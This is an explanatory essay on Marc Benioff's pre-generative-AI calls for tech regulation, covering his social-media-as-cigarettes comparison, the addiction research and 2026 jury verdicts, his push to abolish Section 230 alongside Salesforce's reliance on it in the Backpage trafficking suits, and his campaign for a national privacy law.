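# Marc Benioff's calls to regulate technology companies before generative AI

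## Who Benioff is, and his 2018 comparison of social media to cigarettes

Marc Benioff is the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Salesforce, a business-software company in San Francisco. He spent 13 years at the database company Oracle before starting Salesforce in 1999, and he has owned *Time* magazine since 2018. Salesforce's main product is customer-relationship-management (CRM) software, which businesses use to store and analyse their dealings with customers. Most of these businesses pay by subscription, according to Salesforce's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual filing with US regulators. Salesforce's *RPO Exceeds $72B, Up 14% Y/Y; $15B OCF* (2026), its results statement, reports revenue of $41.5 billion for the year to January 2026, 95 percent of it from subscriptions and support.

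Facebook, by contrast, is free to use and makes its money from advertisers. Its parent company, Meta (2026), reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, of which $196.2 billion came from advertising. Meta can show people more ads the longer they spend on the app, so it has a reason to keep them scrolling that a subscription business mostly lacks.

Benioff began calling for regulation during a period he later described as a "crisis of trust", in an interview that Salesforce summarised. In 2017 Facebook disclosed that Russian operatives had used its network to try to sway American voters. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

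In January 2018, Benioff said government should regulate social media as it regulates cigarettes. Later that year he called for a national privacy law. In 2019 he called for abolishing Section 230, the 1996 US law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content others provide.

### The Davos interview

Benioff compared social media to cigarettes on 23 January 2018, in an interview with the business channel CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Asked how to regulate social media, he answered that "you do it exactly the same way that you regulated the cigarette industry" (Bach, 2018, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Wants to Regulate Facebook Like Cigarettes*). He made four claims in a few sentences, and they should be considered separately because the evidence for them differs a good deal.

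- The product is addictive and bad for the people who use it. He said this flatly of cigarettes. Of technology he said only that it has "addictive qualities".
- Designers are working to make it more addictive, and somebody should rein them in.
- Unseen parties act on the user. ITPro's *Salesforce chief says social media should be regulated like tobacco* has the fuller quotation, in which he speaks of "different forces trying to get you to do certain things".
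- Cigarettes have a minimum age and rules on promotion, and social media has neither. NBC Boston reported this point, and also that he had just been talking about Russian election interference, which explains the "forces".

The last claim is slightly too strong. A 1998 federal law restricts what data websites may collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent, and most platforms responded by setting 13 as their minimum age. But they didn't verify the ages users gave, so in practice he was close to right.

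The "forces" fit the comparison worst. Nobody smokes because a foreign intelligence service has got at the cigarette. The nearest tobacco parallel is advertising, and even there the smoker knows who is paying for the billboard. Benioff was really joining a complaint about health to a complaint about political manipulation, and tobacco law has little to offer on the second. (A rule that political advertisers must identify themselves would do more, and it has nothing to do with cigarettes.)

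According to The National, he wanted government to tell people whether using social media is good or bad for them, but he offered no detailed scheme and proposed no bill, agency or age limit. He also said government would have to be involved in technology, as it is in financial services, consumer goods and food. On a Davos panel about trust, which Verdict covered, he argued that some technology had become so powerful that even the companies selling it did not understand how people were abusing it. He also complained about chief executives who deny a problem on stage and then have to admit to it piece by piece.

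Others made similar charges that month. Investors had just pressed Apple over teenagers' attachment to their phones. Two days after Benioff's interview, the financier George Soros accused Facebook and Google of deliberately engineering addiction, Bach (2018) reported in *‘A Web of Totalitarian Control’*. Soros based his argument on monopoly and wanted the law to treat the companies as public utilities, whereas Benioff based his on health. Gooding (2018), in *Tech’s unhealthy future*, thought the health framing was the one to watch, because if the public came to equate heavy use with addiction, Facebook would have to confront it.

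Benioff soon made the comparison without qualification. "Facebook is the new cigarettes," he told CNN in September 2018, in an interview that Salesforce (2018) publicised, adding that he did not trust the industry to regulate itself. He later repeated the comparison, saying that the company was "after your kids" and that government should break it up, according to The Independent's *Facebook is ‘the new cigarettes for our society’, says tech CEO*. Breaking up a company is a remedy for monopoly, but it would not obviously reduce addiction, because the smaller companies would still compete for teenagers' time.

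### What the cigarette rules would look like for social media

"Exactly the same way" is a testable phrase, since American tobacco regulation consists of a fairly short list of measures.

| US measure on cigarettes | Nearest counterpart for social media | What Benioff asked for in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| A health warning on every pack, since 1966 | A warning screen in the app | Something close: a government verdict on whether use is good or bad for people |
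| A ban on radio and television advertising, since 1971 | Limits on how platforms promote themselves, above all to children | He noted the gap and proposed no rule |
| A minimum age to buy: 18 in most states in 2018, 21 nationwide since December 2019 | A minimum age for an account, with real checks | He noted the gap and named no age |
| A federal tax of $1.01 a pack, plus state taxes | A tax on advertising revenue or on time spent | Nothing |
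| Lawsuits, leading to a 1998 settlement worth about $206 billion over 25 years to 46 states | Lawsuits by users and states over harm | Nothing in the interview |
| Product standards: since 2009 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may limit nicotine | Limits on endless feeds and autoplay | He wanted designers reined in and did not say how |

Product standards, in the bottom row, matter most because only they address Benioff's main complaint. Warnings, age limits and taxes all leave the product as addictive as before. But product standards are also the part of tobacco law that regulators have used least. The FDA gained its power over nicotine in 2009 and did not propose a general cap for cigarettes until January 2025. Copying the tobacco rules would therefore give regulators little control over the designers of social media.

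A cigarette tax is also a poor model for regulating social media. It discourages smoking by raising the price, to which young people are especially sensitive, but Facebook is free to use. A tax on its advertising revenue would fall on the company without discouraging users. If legislators tied the rate to the time users spend on Facebook, the tax would at least change the company's incentives.

Section 230 was the main obstacle to lawsuits in 2018. A year later, Benioff called for abolishing it, which would have removed that obstacle, though he gave other reasons for doing so.

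### Whether the comparison holds

Unlike cigarettes, which deliver nicotine, social media puts no drug into the body, and neither of the two standard manuals of psychiatric diagnosis lists social media addiction as a disorder. People can still lose control of a habit that involves no drug, such as gambling, so the useful question is how common this is among social media users.

The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to measure how addictive social media is in *Digital Addiction* (2022), a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They paid some participants to cut down for a while and gave some a tool for limiting their own future screen time. The people who were paid kept using social media less after the payments stopped, as one would expect of a habit. The people with the tool used it, which suggests they weren't content with how much they scrolled.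 Using a model based on both results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, a large share, but one that leaves more than two thirds of use that people, on reflection, seem to want.

The average harm looks small. Facebook opened to American colleges in batches between 2004 and 2006, which let Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), compare students whose college had just got access with students still waiting. Access worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 53rd percentile of distress. This is good causal evidence, but it covers only college students and an early Facebook that had few of the features people now complain about.

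The evidence on minors comes from weaker study designs and is more mixed. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. Yunyu Xiao and colleagues, in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors* (2025), asked a better question by looking at compulsion instead of hours, such as whether a child had tried to stop and failed. They followed 4,285 American children from about the age of ten, and nearly a third reported increasingly addictive use of social media. Children with high or rising scores had roughly two to three times the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, while total screen time at the outset did not predict either. Because the study was observational,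 it cannot rule out that unhappiness makes children use their phones more compulsively.

Smoking, by comparison, multiplies the risk of lung cancer 15 to 30 times. No research on social media has found an effect near that size. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion piece, goes further and argues that experts keep rejecting the addiction premise altogether. That seems partly right, since the medical label is doubtful, but the results of Allcott's experiment are hard to explain unless people have lost some control over their social media use.

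Another objection concerns speech, and Gavin Newsom, then California's lieutenant governor, raised it as soon as the interview aired. According to CBS News' *Salesforce CEO Benioff Compares Facebook To 'Big Tobacco'*, he opposed any regulation, called it "a very dangerous game" for politicians to start deciding what is true, and wanted the platforms to sort out their own algorithms. This is a fair answer to Benioff's argument about hidden forces, since a government that polices manipulation must judge content, but a poor one to his argument about addictive design, since officials can set a minimum age or switch off autoplay without deciding what is true.

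However, American courts may treat rules about a platform's design as limits on speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of other people's posts as the platform's own expression. A rule about how a feed ranks posts therefore has to survive First Amendment review, unlike a rule about nicotine.

Social media also does people some good, which is hard to say of cigarettes. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid a random group of users to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left knew less about the news, but they also became slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations, and less politically polarised. Alcohol is probably the better comparison, and Bach reported that Benioff mentioned drinking alongside smoking.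 Alcohol laws leave most adults to manage their own drinking and mainly target young people and the worst abuses.

### What juries and legislators have done since

Lawsuits, which Benioff did not mention in the interview, have so far progressed furthest in the United States. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) describes the first case of its kind, in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman who appeared in court as Kaley, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Because Section 230 protects companies from liability for what users post, her lawyers brought a design claim, which is a claim that the way a company built its product caused harm. They cited endless feeds and autoplay.

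On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial for undisclosed sums. On 24 March, in a case brought by state prosecutors, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million.

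Meta replied that teen mental health is too complex to attribute to a single app. YouTube argued that it is not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). In June the trial judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July. Meta said it would also appeal in New Mexico.

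These sums are tiny for the defendants. At its 2025 rate, Meta takes in $6 million about every 16 minutes and $375 million in well under a day. The threat is the thousands of similar suits behind Kaley's, and Meta warned investors in January 2026 that its youth trials might end in a material loss. Individual smokers sued tobacco companies for about four decades and collected almost nothing, while state governments got the $206 billion, which suggests that the states' cases are the ones to watch.

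Later individual cases have tended to end without a verdict. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July a Florida teenager dropped his suit against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him. In October a court began choosing jurors for a trial of Meta and Snap over features such as endless scrolling, according to *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction* (CBS News). *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that at the end of that month Meta settled mid-trial with a teenager who blamed Instagram and Facebook for damage to her mental health. The appeals in the Los Angeles case matter more because there have been so few verdicts.

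The main legal criticism comes from Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What* (2026). It calls Meta a terrible company, but warns that the plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial choices about other people's posts as product defects, which guts Section 230 without repealing it. The criticism has some merit. An endless feed of dull posts would hold nobody's attention, so the harm never comes from the design alone. But Meta could end the endless feed tomorrow without deleting a single post, and that looks much more like changing a product than censoring a speaker. This argument is harder to make for a ranking algorithm than for autoplay.

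Legislators have taken up the two tobacco rules that Benioff came closest to requesting. Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect on 10 December 2025. Large platforms must take reasonable steps to keep younger children from holding accounts or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Children and their parents face no penalties.

California chose to require warnings under AB 56, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Platforms must show users under 18 a notice about mental health harms when they first open the app each day. After three hours of use, platforms must show a longer notice that users cannot skip for 30 seconds, and repeat it every hour after that. Such laws may not survive legal challenges. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law requiring platforms to show young users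 information about social media's effects on them, because it probably compelled the companies to speak. Cigarette makers have had to display warnings for 60 years, but the science behind those warnings is much less open to dispute.

### Philip Morris and Facebook as business partners

In 2019 BuzzFeed News' *As Marc Benioff Calls For A Better World* reported that, despite Benioff's comparison, his own company worked with cigarette makers and encouraged clients to spend money with Facebook. Salesforce had invited one cigarette maker, Philip Morris International, to present at Dreamforce, its annual conference. There, Salesforce vice president Randhir Kalsi praised the tobacco company as "incredible" for its focus on the customer and said he hoped to get one of its executives on stage with Benioff. A Salesforce blog post from September 2019 encouraged the spending on Facebook and named Facebook,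 Instagram and Messenger as places to find and serve customers. Salesforce did not respond to the reporter's questions.

The Philip Morris connection is embarrassing, but it barely weakens Benioff's argument. He had asked government to regulate social media as it regulates tobacco, and tobacco companies are legal businesses that buy software. The advice about Facebook is more awkward. Salesforce sells marketing tools, which are worth more to clients when many people spend time where the clients can reach them, so the company profited indirectly from the habit Benioff was comparing to smoking. This also weakens the suspicion that he attacked Facebook for commercial gain, since rules that shrank Facebook's audience would have hurt Salesforce's marketing customers too.

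## His call to abolish Section 230, and Salesforce's use of it in court

The same BuzzFeed News article made a more serious charge. It reported that on 16 October 2019, the day Benioff called for the abolition of Section 230, Salesforce's lawyers relied on the law to resist a lawsuit over sex trafficking. Whether the proposal was sound and the charge fair depends on what the law protects.

### The three-part test

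Before 1996, American courts treated booksellers more leniently than publishers. A bookseller was generally liable for an unlawful book only if he had reason to know what was in it. In *Section 230*, her notes on a Justice Department workshop, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2020) recorded that among early online services, CompuServe did little monitoring and escaped liability, while Prodigy moderated its users' posts and lost in court. A service that moderated posts therefore ran a bigger legal risk than one that did nothing.

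Congress removed that risk with a sentence of 26 words. It works as a defence, so the company has to establish that it applies. Judge David Hamilton (2023), in *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc*, divided it into three parts:

- The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which covers almost any website or app.
- The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
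- Somebody else provided that information.

There are exceptions, among them federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some sex-trafficking claims.

Suppose a Facebook user falsely writes that a dentist has been convicted of defrauding her patients, and half of them leave. Today the dentist can sue the user. If she sues Facebook, she will lose under Section 230, because Facebook runs an online service, defamation is a claim about publishing, and the user wrote the post. She loses even if she complained and Facebook left the post up. Section 230 would not protect Facebook if one of its employees had written the post as part of the job.

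After repeal she could sue Facebook too, but she would still have to prove that the statement was false and damaging, that Facebook published it, and that Facebook was at fault. It is hard to predict how much fault courts would require. Another set of notes by Tushnet (2020), *DOJ Section 230 Roundtable, afternoon*, describes three levels of responsibility in the standard summary of American common law: publishers, distributors such as bookshops, and providers of mere equipment, such as telephone companies. If judges treated Facebook as a distributor, her complaint would matter a great deal, because it would give Facebook reason to know about the post. If they followed the Prodigy case, Facebook would be responsible for the post much as a newspaper is for a reader's letter.

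The First Amendment would limit her claim either way. On a matter of public concern, a private person has to show that the defendant was at least careless, and a politician or celebrity has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. One view recorded at the workshop was that the First Amendment might itself require something much like Section 230.

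In practice, Facebook would probably delete the post as soon as the dentist complained, because one post earns it almost nothing and a lawsuit is expensive. That would help her, but a dentist who really had been convicted could send the same complaint, and Facebook would have the same reason to delete the post.

### What Benioff said in October 2019

Benioff was promoting his book *Trailblazer* that week. In a CNN interview carried by CBS News (2019), he called Section 230 "the most dangerous law on the books right now" and wanted it abolished. His immediate complaint was that Facebook had agreed to run advertisements from Donald Trump's campaign that contained false claims. He said there was "no question" that he would have refused them, and he wanted Congress to require truthful advertising on social media. He also worried that political organisations could target the voters whom the platforms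 know to be open to persuasion.

In the same interview he said Facebook should "probably" be broken up. In the fuller quotation that Competition Policy International published, he said this was because Facebook kept buying other companies and mixing their users' data with its own. He pointed out that most Americans did not know it owned Instagram and WhatsApp.

He tweeted that day that "Facebook is a publisher", that it must be accountable for propaganda, and that Section 230 was "indemnifying" it. At the Knight-Bagehot dinner, a gathering of journalists in New York, he said the law gave "a lot of air cover to a lot of organizations", according to Next TV's *'Time' Owner Benioff*. Asked there about breaking up Facebook, he said "Absolutely". He qualified his cigarette comparison, saying he had wanted a metaphor for new technology in general and had not meant to single out Facebook. Calls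 to abolish the law had become less unusual by then. Fortune (2019) noted that people who had recently hailed it as a pillar of the internet economy were now hearing it blamed for fake news, terrorist propaganda and revenge porn.

Benioff's argument about publishers came from owning *Time*. The magazine can be held liable for printing a defamatory article, while Facebook is not liable for what its users write, even though it shows far more material to far more people and makes money from it. He thought the same rule should apply to both.

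This argument has some merit, because Facebook ranks and recommends posts and sells advertising around them, while a telephone company only carries calls. The platforms' position in *Moody v. NetChoice* that ranking is their own expression is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they are not speaking. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* and held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's own recommendations.

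Still, *Time*'s editors choose each article before it appears, while nobody at Facebook has read most of what appears there. Section 230 protects *Time* when a reader posts a defamatory comment on the magazine's website, and leaves Facebook liable for what it writes itself, because the law does not sort companies into publishers and platforms.

### The replies from Masnick and Keller

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, made that point in *Marc Benioff Calls For Section 230 To Be Abolished*. He also objected to the word "indemnifying", because the law leaves liability with the person who spoke and does not pay anyone's damages. Masnick is right about the word but a bit uncharitable about publishers. Benioff wanted to abolish the law because of how it treats Facebook, so he was presumably describing how the law ought to treat it.

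Masnick's objection about political advertising is stronger. Truth-in-advertising laws cover commercial speech, and he saw no chance that the Supreme Court would let Congress extend them to politics. That seems right, or close to it. Treating Facebook exactly like a newspaper wouldn't help much either. The leading case on defamation and the press, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), was about a political advertisement containing errors, and the newspaper that had printed it won. Most propaganda also defames nobody in particular, so nobody could sue over it.

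Repeal would therefore help people like the dentist a fair amount but do very little about the propaganda that Benioff kept mentioning. It would also help people who say social media harmed them as children, although juries found for such plaintiffs in 2026 while the law was still in force.

Daphne Keller, then director of intermediary liability at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, told BuzzFeed News that "just crossing out 230 and leaving the courts to figure it out" would be "catastrophic". She expected years of uncertainty that would hurt small companies, which cannot afford to litigate, more than large ones. Facebook could hire more moderators and lawyers, while a new competitor might not survive its first big case. Abolishing Section 230 could therefore strengthen Facebook's position, although Benioff wanted the company broken up. Masnick applied the same argument to Salesforce,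 which could pay an expensive law firm to defend it when smaller software companies could not.

Keller objects to repealing Section 230 without replacing it, and a replacement with clear rules would answer much of that objection. Benioff asked in his tweet for "standards & practices decided by law", which hints at a replacement, but he did not describe one.

An August 2026 ruling also made it less clear how much protection is left to repeal. The federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. On the page Masnick and Beadon, *section 230*, Masnick argued that this removed the part that mattered, because the law's real value lay in getting bad cases thrown out as early as possible. If he is right, small companies are already starting to bear some of the cost Keller feared.

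### Backpage and the trafficking lawsuits

Backpage was a classified advertising site founded in 2004. By the mid-2010s it earned almost all its money from "adult" advertisements, some of which offered children for sex. Salesforce signed its first contract with Backpage in late 2013 and supplied it with CRM software until 2018, when federal authorities seized the site and Backpage pleaded guilty to human trafficking.

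The parties dispute what else Salesforce supplied. According to the complaint that Hamilton summarised, Salesforce designed software specifically for Backpage and gave it tailored support, consulting the site's managers at least five times between November 2013 and April 2017. Salesforce also allegedly provided the technical infrastructure when Backpage feared seizure and wanted a duplicate of its systems so that it could move abroad. The plaintiffs also say that Salesforce had every reason to know what business Backpage was in. The *San Francisco Chronicle*, Salesforce's hometown newspaper, published at least 400 prominent articles about Backpage between 2009 and 2017. Salesforce says it was only a software vendor and played no active part in trafficking.

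Fifty anonymous women were the first to sue Salesforce. They pointed out in their complaint that the company had been publicising its own campaign against trafficking while it worked with Backpage, according to ITPro's *Salesforce sued over dealings with sex trafficking site*. By October 2019 Salesforce faced seven suits, and the plaintiffs' lead trial lawyer, Annie McAdams, told BuzzFeed News that it had invoked Section 230 in all of them. On the day of the tweet, Salesforce's lawyers filed objections in Harris County, Texas, to the plaintiffs' requests for evidence, arguing that the law gave the company immunity from suit.

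The later federal cases rest on a trafficking law that Congress broadened in 2008. It lets victims sue for damages from anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that the person "knew or should have known" had engaged in trafficking. Salesforce answered that the harm had come from advertisements other people wrote, and that the suits therefore treated it as the publisher of those advertisements.

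Trial judges disagreed on whether Section 230 protected Salesforce. In March 2021 Judge Andrew Hanen in Houston refused to grant the company immunity, according to the Houston Chronicle's *Houston Judge* (2021). In 2022 a federal judge in Chicago accepted the defence and dismissed a suit by a young woman whom the court papers call G.G. She had run away from home at 13, and a trafficker had advertised her on Backpage. Her mother found photographs of her there in 2016. Backpage referred the mother to a charity for missing children and left the advertisement up.

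The appeals court in Chicago revived G.G.'s suit in August 2023, by two votes to one. Hamilton wrote for the majority that she was suing Salesforce for helping Backpage grow, a claim that did not depend on Salesforce having published anything. Backpage was a publisher, and there would have been no case without its advertisements, but that did not make its software supplier a publisher too. Judge Thomas Kirsch dissented over the trafficking law. He thought G.G. had to show that Salesforce should have known about her in particular, and he warned that the majority's reading would cover nearly every company that did regular, personalised business with Backpage after the public allegations began.

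The Houston cases reached another federal appeals court in December 2024, and Salesforce lost again. This time it argued that third-party advertisements were its only link to the plaintiffs' injuries, so any claim must treat it as the advertisements' publisher. In *A.B. v. Salesforce*, Judge David Morales (2024) called this the "only-link theory" and rejected it. First, Congress had barred courts only from treating a service as a publisher, not from hearing every claim in which other people's speech plays a part. Second, if immunity depended on there being no other link, a company that published someone else's defamatory statement could lose its protection by also doing something else, even though the law was written to protect publishers of such statements.

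The court asked instead what Salesforce would have had to do to avoid liability. In 2008 it had rejected a suit against MySpace for failing to protect a minor from predators, because MySpace could have complied only by monitoring and deleting what users posted, which is a publisher's work. Salesforce could have complied by not selling its services to Backpage. The evidence showed that it had no part in screening, hosting, editing or arranging the advertisements. The Section 230 defence failed because a company so far removed from publishing has a weak claim to a publisher's protection.

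Neither ruling found Salesforce liable. Hamilton had to assume that the allegations were true, and Morales wrote that "immunity and liability are distinct".

The suits have moved slowly since. In January 2026 an Illinois judge let G.G.'s civil claim go ahead but dismissed a claim based on criminal liability (Wood, 2026, *Ill. Judge Trims Revived Salesforce Sex-Trafficking Suit*). On 10 March the consolidated Illinois cases were paused (Kim, 2026, *Salesforce Wins Stay Of Backpage Trafficking Cases In Illinois*). The trafficking law makes civil suits wait for criminal proceedings over the same events, and Michael Lacey, a co-founder of Backpage, is appealing a money-laundering conviction. The plaintiffs lost their September trial date as a result, according to *'This Is Just a Delay'* (2026). The Texas litigation had no trial date as of April, according to *Salesforce & Backpage Trafficking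 Lawsuit Update* (2026) on OpenClassActions, a site that tracks lawsuits.

### Should a software vendor be liable at all?

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the courts have gone badly wrong in the cases against Salesforce. He calls them "tertiary liability" cases because the trafficker harmed the victim, Backpage served the trafficker and Salesforce served Backpage. In *The Fifth Circuit's Campaign to Undermine Section 230 Is Making Progress*, he argues that plaintiffs can now get around Section 230 by suing a website's suppliers, who may face a greater risk of liability than the website. He adds that suppliers struggle to defend themselves because they know little about what their customers' customers did. No court held Backpage liable for trafficking before the government shut it down, so he asks how a vendor could have been expected to judge it liable.

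The January 2026 ruling added to Goldman's worry. The judge applied a negligence standard and found that Salesforce had knowingly benefited because Backpage paid it $1.4 million. Goldman (2026) wrote in *Salesforce Still Can't Avoid Tertiary Liability FOSTA Claims* that, under this reasoning, many vendors could become liable for standard services and would have to judge for themselves whether each customer's business was legal.

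The courts have drawn a line that answers some of this. Hamilton assumed that selling off-the-shelf software would not count as taking part in a venture, any more than delivering a pizza would, and the Illinois judge said the same of limited technical support. But business-software companies compete on tailored support, so many ordinary contracts fall near the line. This difficulty comes from the trafficking law, in which Congress chose the words "should have known". That standard would apply to a vendor that publishes nothing, whether or not Section 230 existed.

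### The charge of hypocrisy

The obvious defence of Benioff is that a company may use a law its chief executive wants to change, just as a supporter of higher taxes can claim every deduction in good conscience. If Salesforce alone had given up Section 230, Facebook would have kept it, and Salesforce's shareholders would have paid for the gesture. Goldman suggests Salesforce should have given it up anyway.

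That defence is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't cover everything here. Benioff objected to Section 230 because it let companies escape responsibility for harm, and his own company was using it to escape a suit by people who said they had been harmed. He could at least have mentioned this. Salesforce was also doing more than claiming a deduction. It wanted courts to apply the law to a company that had published nothing, and both appeals courts held that the text did not stretch so far. (The argument was not frivolous, since a federal judge accepted it in 2022.)

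Salesforce's use of Section 230 in court does not weaken the case for repeal. If anything, Benioff could have made a stronger case by citing Backpage, a Salesforce customer, than he did by citing Facebook's political advertisements. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Backpage from lawsuits by trafficking victims, and Congress had to pass a new law to create an exception.

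### Repeal bills in late 2026

Congress has moved closer to Benioff's position since 2019 but has not adopted it. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which Lindsey Graham introduced that December with nine co-sponsors from both parties, would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. The delay is meant as a threat to technology companies. Senator Richard Blumenthal told them to "either negotiate sensible reforms now or lose your absolute immunity forever", according to *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Senator Dick Durbin's office.

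Harriet Hageman, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives a day earlier. The bill would end Section 230 after 31 December 2026, but it had no co-sponsors as of April, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 6746* (2026).

The supporters want different things. Durbin wants platforms to take down more abuse. Senator Marsha Blackburn, another sponsor, complains that platforms censor conservatives, and Hageman presented her bill as a curb on censorship. Repeal would probably disappoint Blackburn and Hageman, because a company that can be sued over the posts it leaves up has good reason to remove more.

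The Senate sponsors hoped for a vote in February 2026, Fox News reported. Benioff had attacked the law again in January, this time with AI in mind, Fortune (2026) reported. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on possible changes on 18 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026). A week later, Durbin cited the new social media verdicts as a reason to pass the bill, according to MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026). Yet Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546* lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to that committee. The two repeal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

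A narrower bill, written by Durbin and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, has better prospects. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Recklessness is harder to prove than the negligence alleged against Salesforce. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that in November the bill was part of a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill. The two senators also introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing cases of online harm to minors into private arbitration, and at a hearing the next day Hawley accused the gaming platform Roblox of doing so. Durbin, who retires in January, urged Congress to pass the defence bill in the last days of the session.

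## His campaign for a national privacy law

Benioff called for a national privacy law on *CBS This Morning* on 16 May 2018, 17 months before he attacked Section 230. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect nine days after the interview. In Europe "your data belongs to you", he said, while American companies could do "basically whatever they want" with the data they collected. He wanted companies to disclose how they gather and use personal information. He also wanted a right to be forgotten, which he pictured as a button that would permanently delete a person's data. Salesforce has since campaigned for a national privacy law.

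He expanded on this in a commentary for Politico on 19 June, adding an argument for uniform rules. States had begun to propose their own privacy laws, and he warned of 50 sets of rules under which a person's privacy "would depend on a ZIP code", according to Salesforce's summary. He pointed out that Canada, Japan and Australia already had general privacy laws, and he offered the GDPR as a model for Congress to adapt to American traditions. He also asked companies to make their terms of service short and clear, according to the TechTarget article *Salesforce's Marc Benioff calls for a national privacy law*.

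The last two requests in Benioff's proposal conflict. TechTarget's reporter found that Salesforce's terms for browser cookies ran to more than 5,000 words. Lindsey Finch, who was in charge of privacy at Salesforce, replied that laws like the GDPR require very detailed information while consumers want something they can read, and called this "a bit of a paradox". The usual solution is to put a short notice before the long one.

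### Rights over data, not ownership

Benioff was wrong to say that the GDPR makes personal data the property of the person it describes. It gives that person rights over the data, including the rights to see it, correct it, take a copy elsewhere, object to some uses of it and, in many cases, have it deleted.

Under the GDPR, a company can hold data about someone who never agreed to it if it has another legal ground, such as a contract with her or a duty to keep tax records. The right to deletion has exceptions for the same reasons, so no law like the GDPR could offer a delete button that always works. But rights protect people better than ownership would in one respect, because a person who consents to the use of her data can withdraw that consent later, while an owner who sells something can lose all claim to it.

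### What happens when a shopper asks for deletion

Suppose a shopper in Dublin buys a coat from an online retailer. The retailer uses Salesforce's CRM software to store her name, address and purchases, and which marketing emails she opened. She gets tired of the emails and asks the retailer to delete her record.

Under the GDPR the retailer is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, so most of the work falls on it:

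- It checks that the request really comes from her.
- It finds her data in all its systems, not only in Salesforce's.
- It decides whether it has a legal reason to keep anything. It will probably have to keep the invoice for the coat, but it has no such reason to keep a list of the emails she opened.
- It deletes the rest, tells other companies to which it passed the data, and answers her, normally within a month.

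Salesforce is the processor, which handles the data for the retailer and on its instructions. It has to give the retailer a way to delete the data and make sure that any subcontractors holding copies delete them too. But it does not decide whether the shopper is entitled to the deletion. If she wrote to Salesforce instead, it would normally pass her request to the retailer, because it should not delete a client's records at a stranger's request.

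If the retailer ignores her, she can complain to a regulator or sue for compensation. Salesforce would be liable only if it broke its own duties as a processor or went against the retailer's instructions. It would lose this lighter treatment if it used her record for its own purposes, because the law would then treat it as a controller.

So the retailer loses a customer record and some staff time, while Salesforce collects the same subscription fee. If the shopper sent the same request to Facebook, Facebook would be the controller and would lose the information that makes her valuable to advertisers. TechTarget raised the possible criticism that it is convenient for Benioff to demand strict privacy rules when his own company mostly processes data for others.

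Finch replied that Salesforce is also a controller "in terms of running our business" and has many responsibilities in that role. This is true but doesn't answer much, because every large company is a controller of data about its own staff and sales prospects. Advertising companies have those duties too, as well as the ones that threaten their revenue. A better reply would have been that Salesforce's clients use personal data for marketing, so its software would be worth less to them if millions of shoppers asked for their data to be deleted. That loss would still have to be weighed against the business a privacy law creates. In an interview with two of its policy experts, Salesforce (2023) promoted Privacy Center, a product that helps clients comply with such laws.

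The criticism about cost seems right, since the burden of the law Benioff proposed would fall mainly on other companies. That is a reason to examine closely the details Salesforce favoured, but it doesn't show that a privacy law is a bad idea.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Congress has divided most over preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law on the same subject. A federal privacy law could set a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, as federal medical privacy rules mostly do. It could instead set a ceiling, replacing even stricter state laws. Congress did this for commercial email in 2003, overriding a tougher California law weeks before it was due to take effect.

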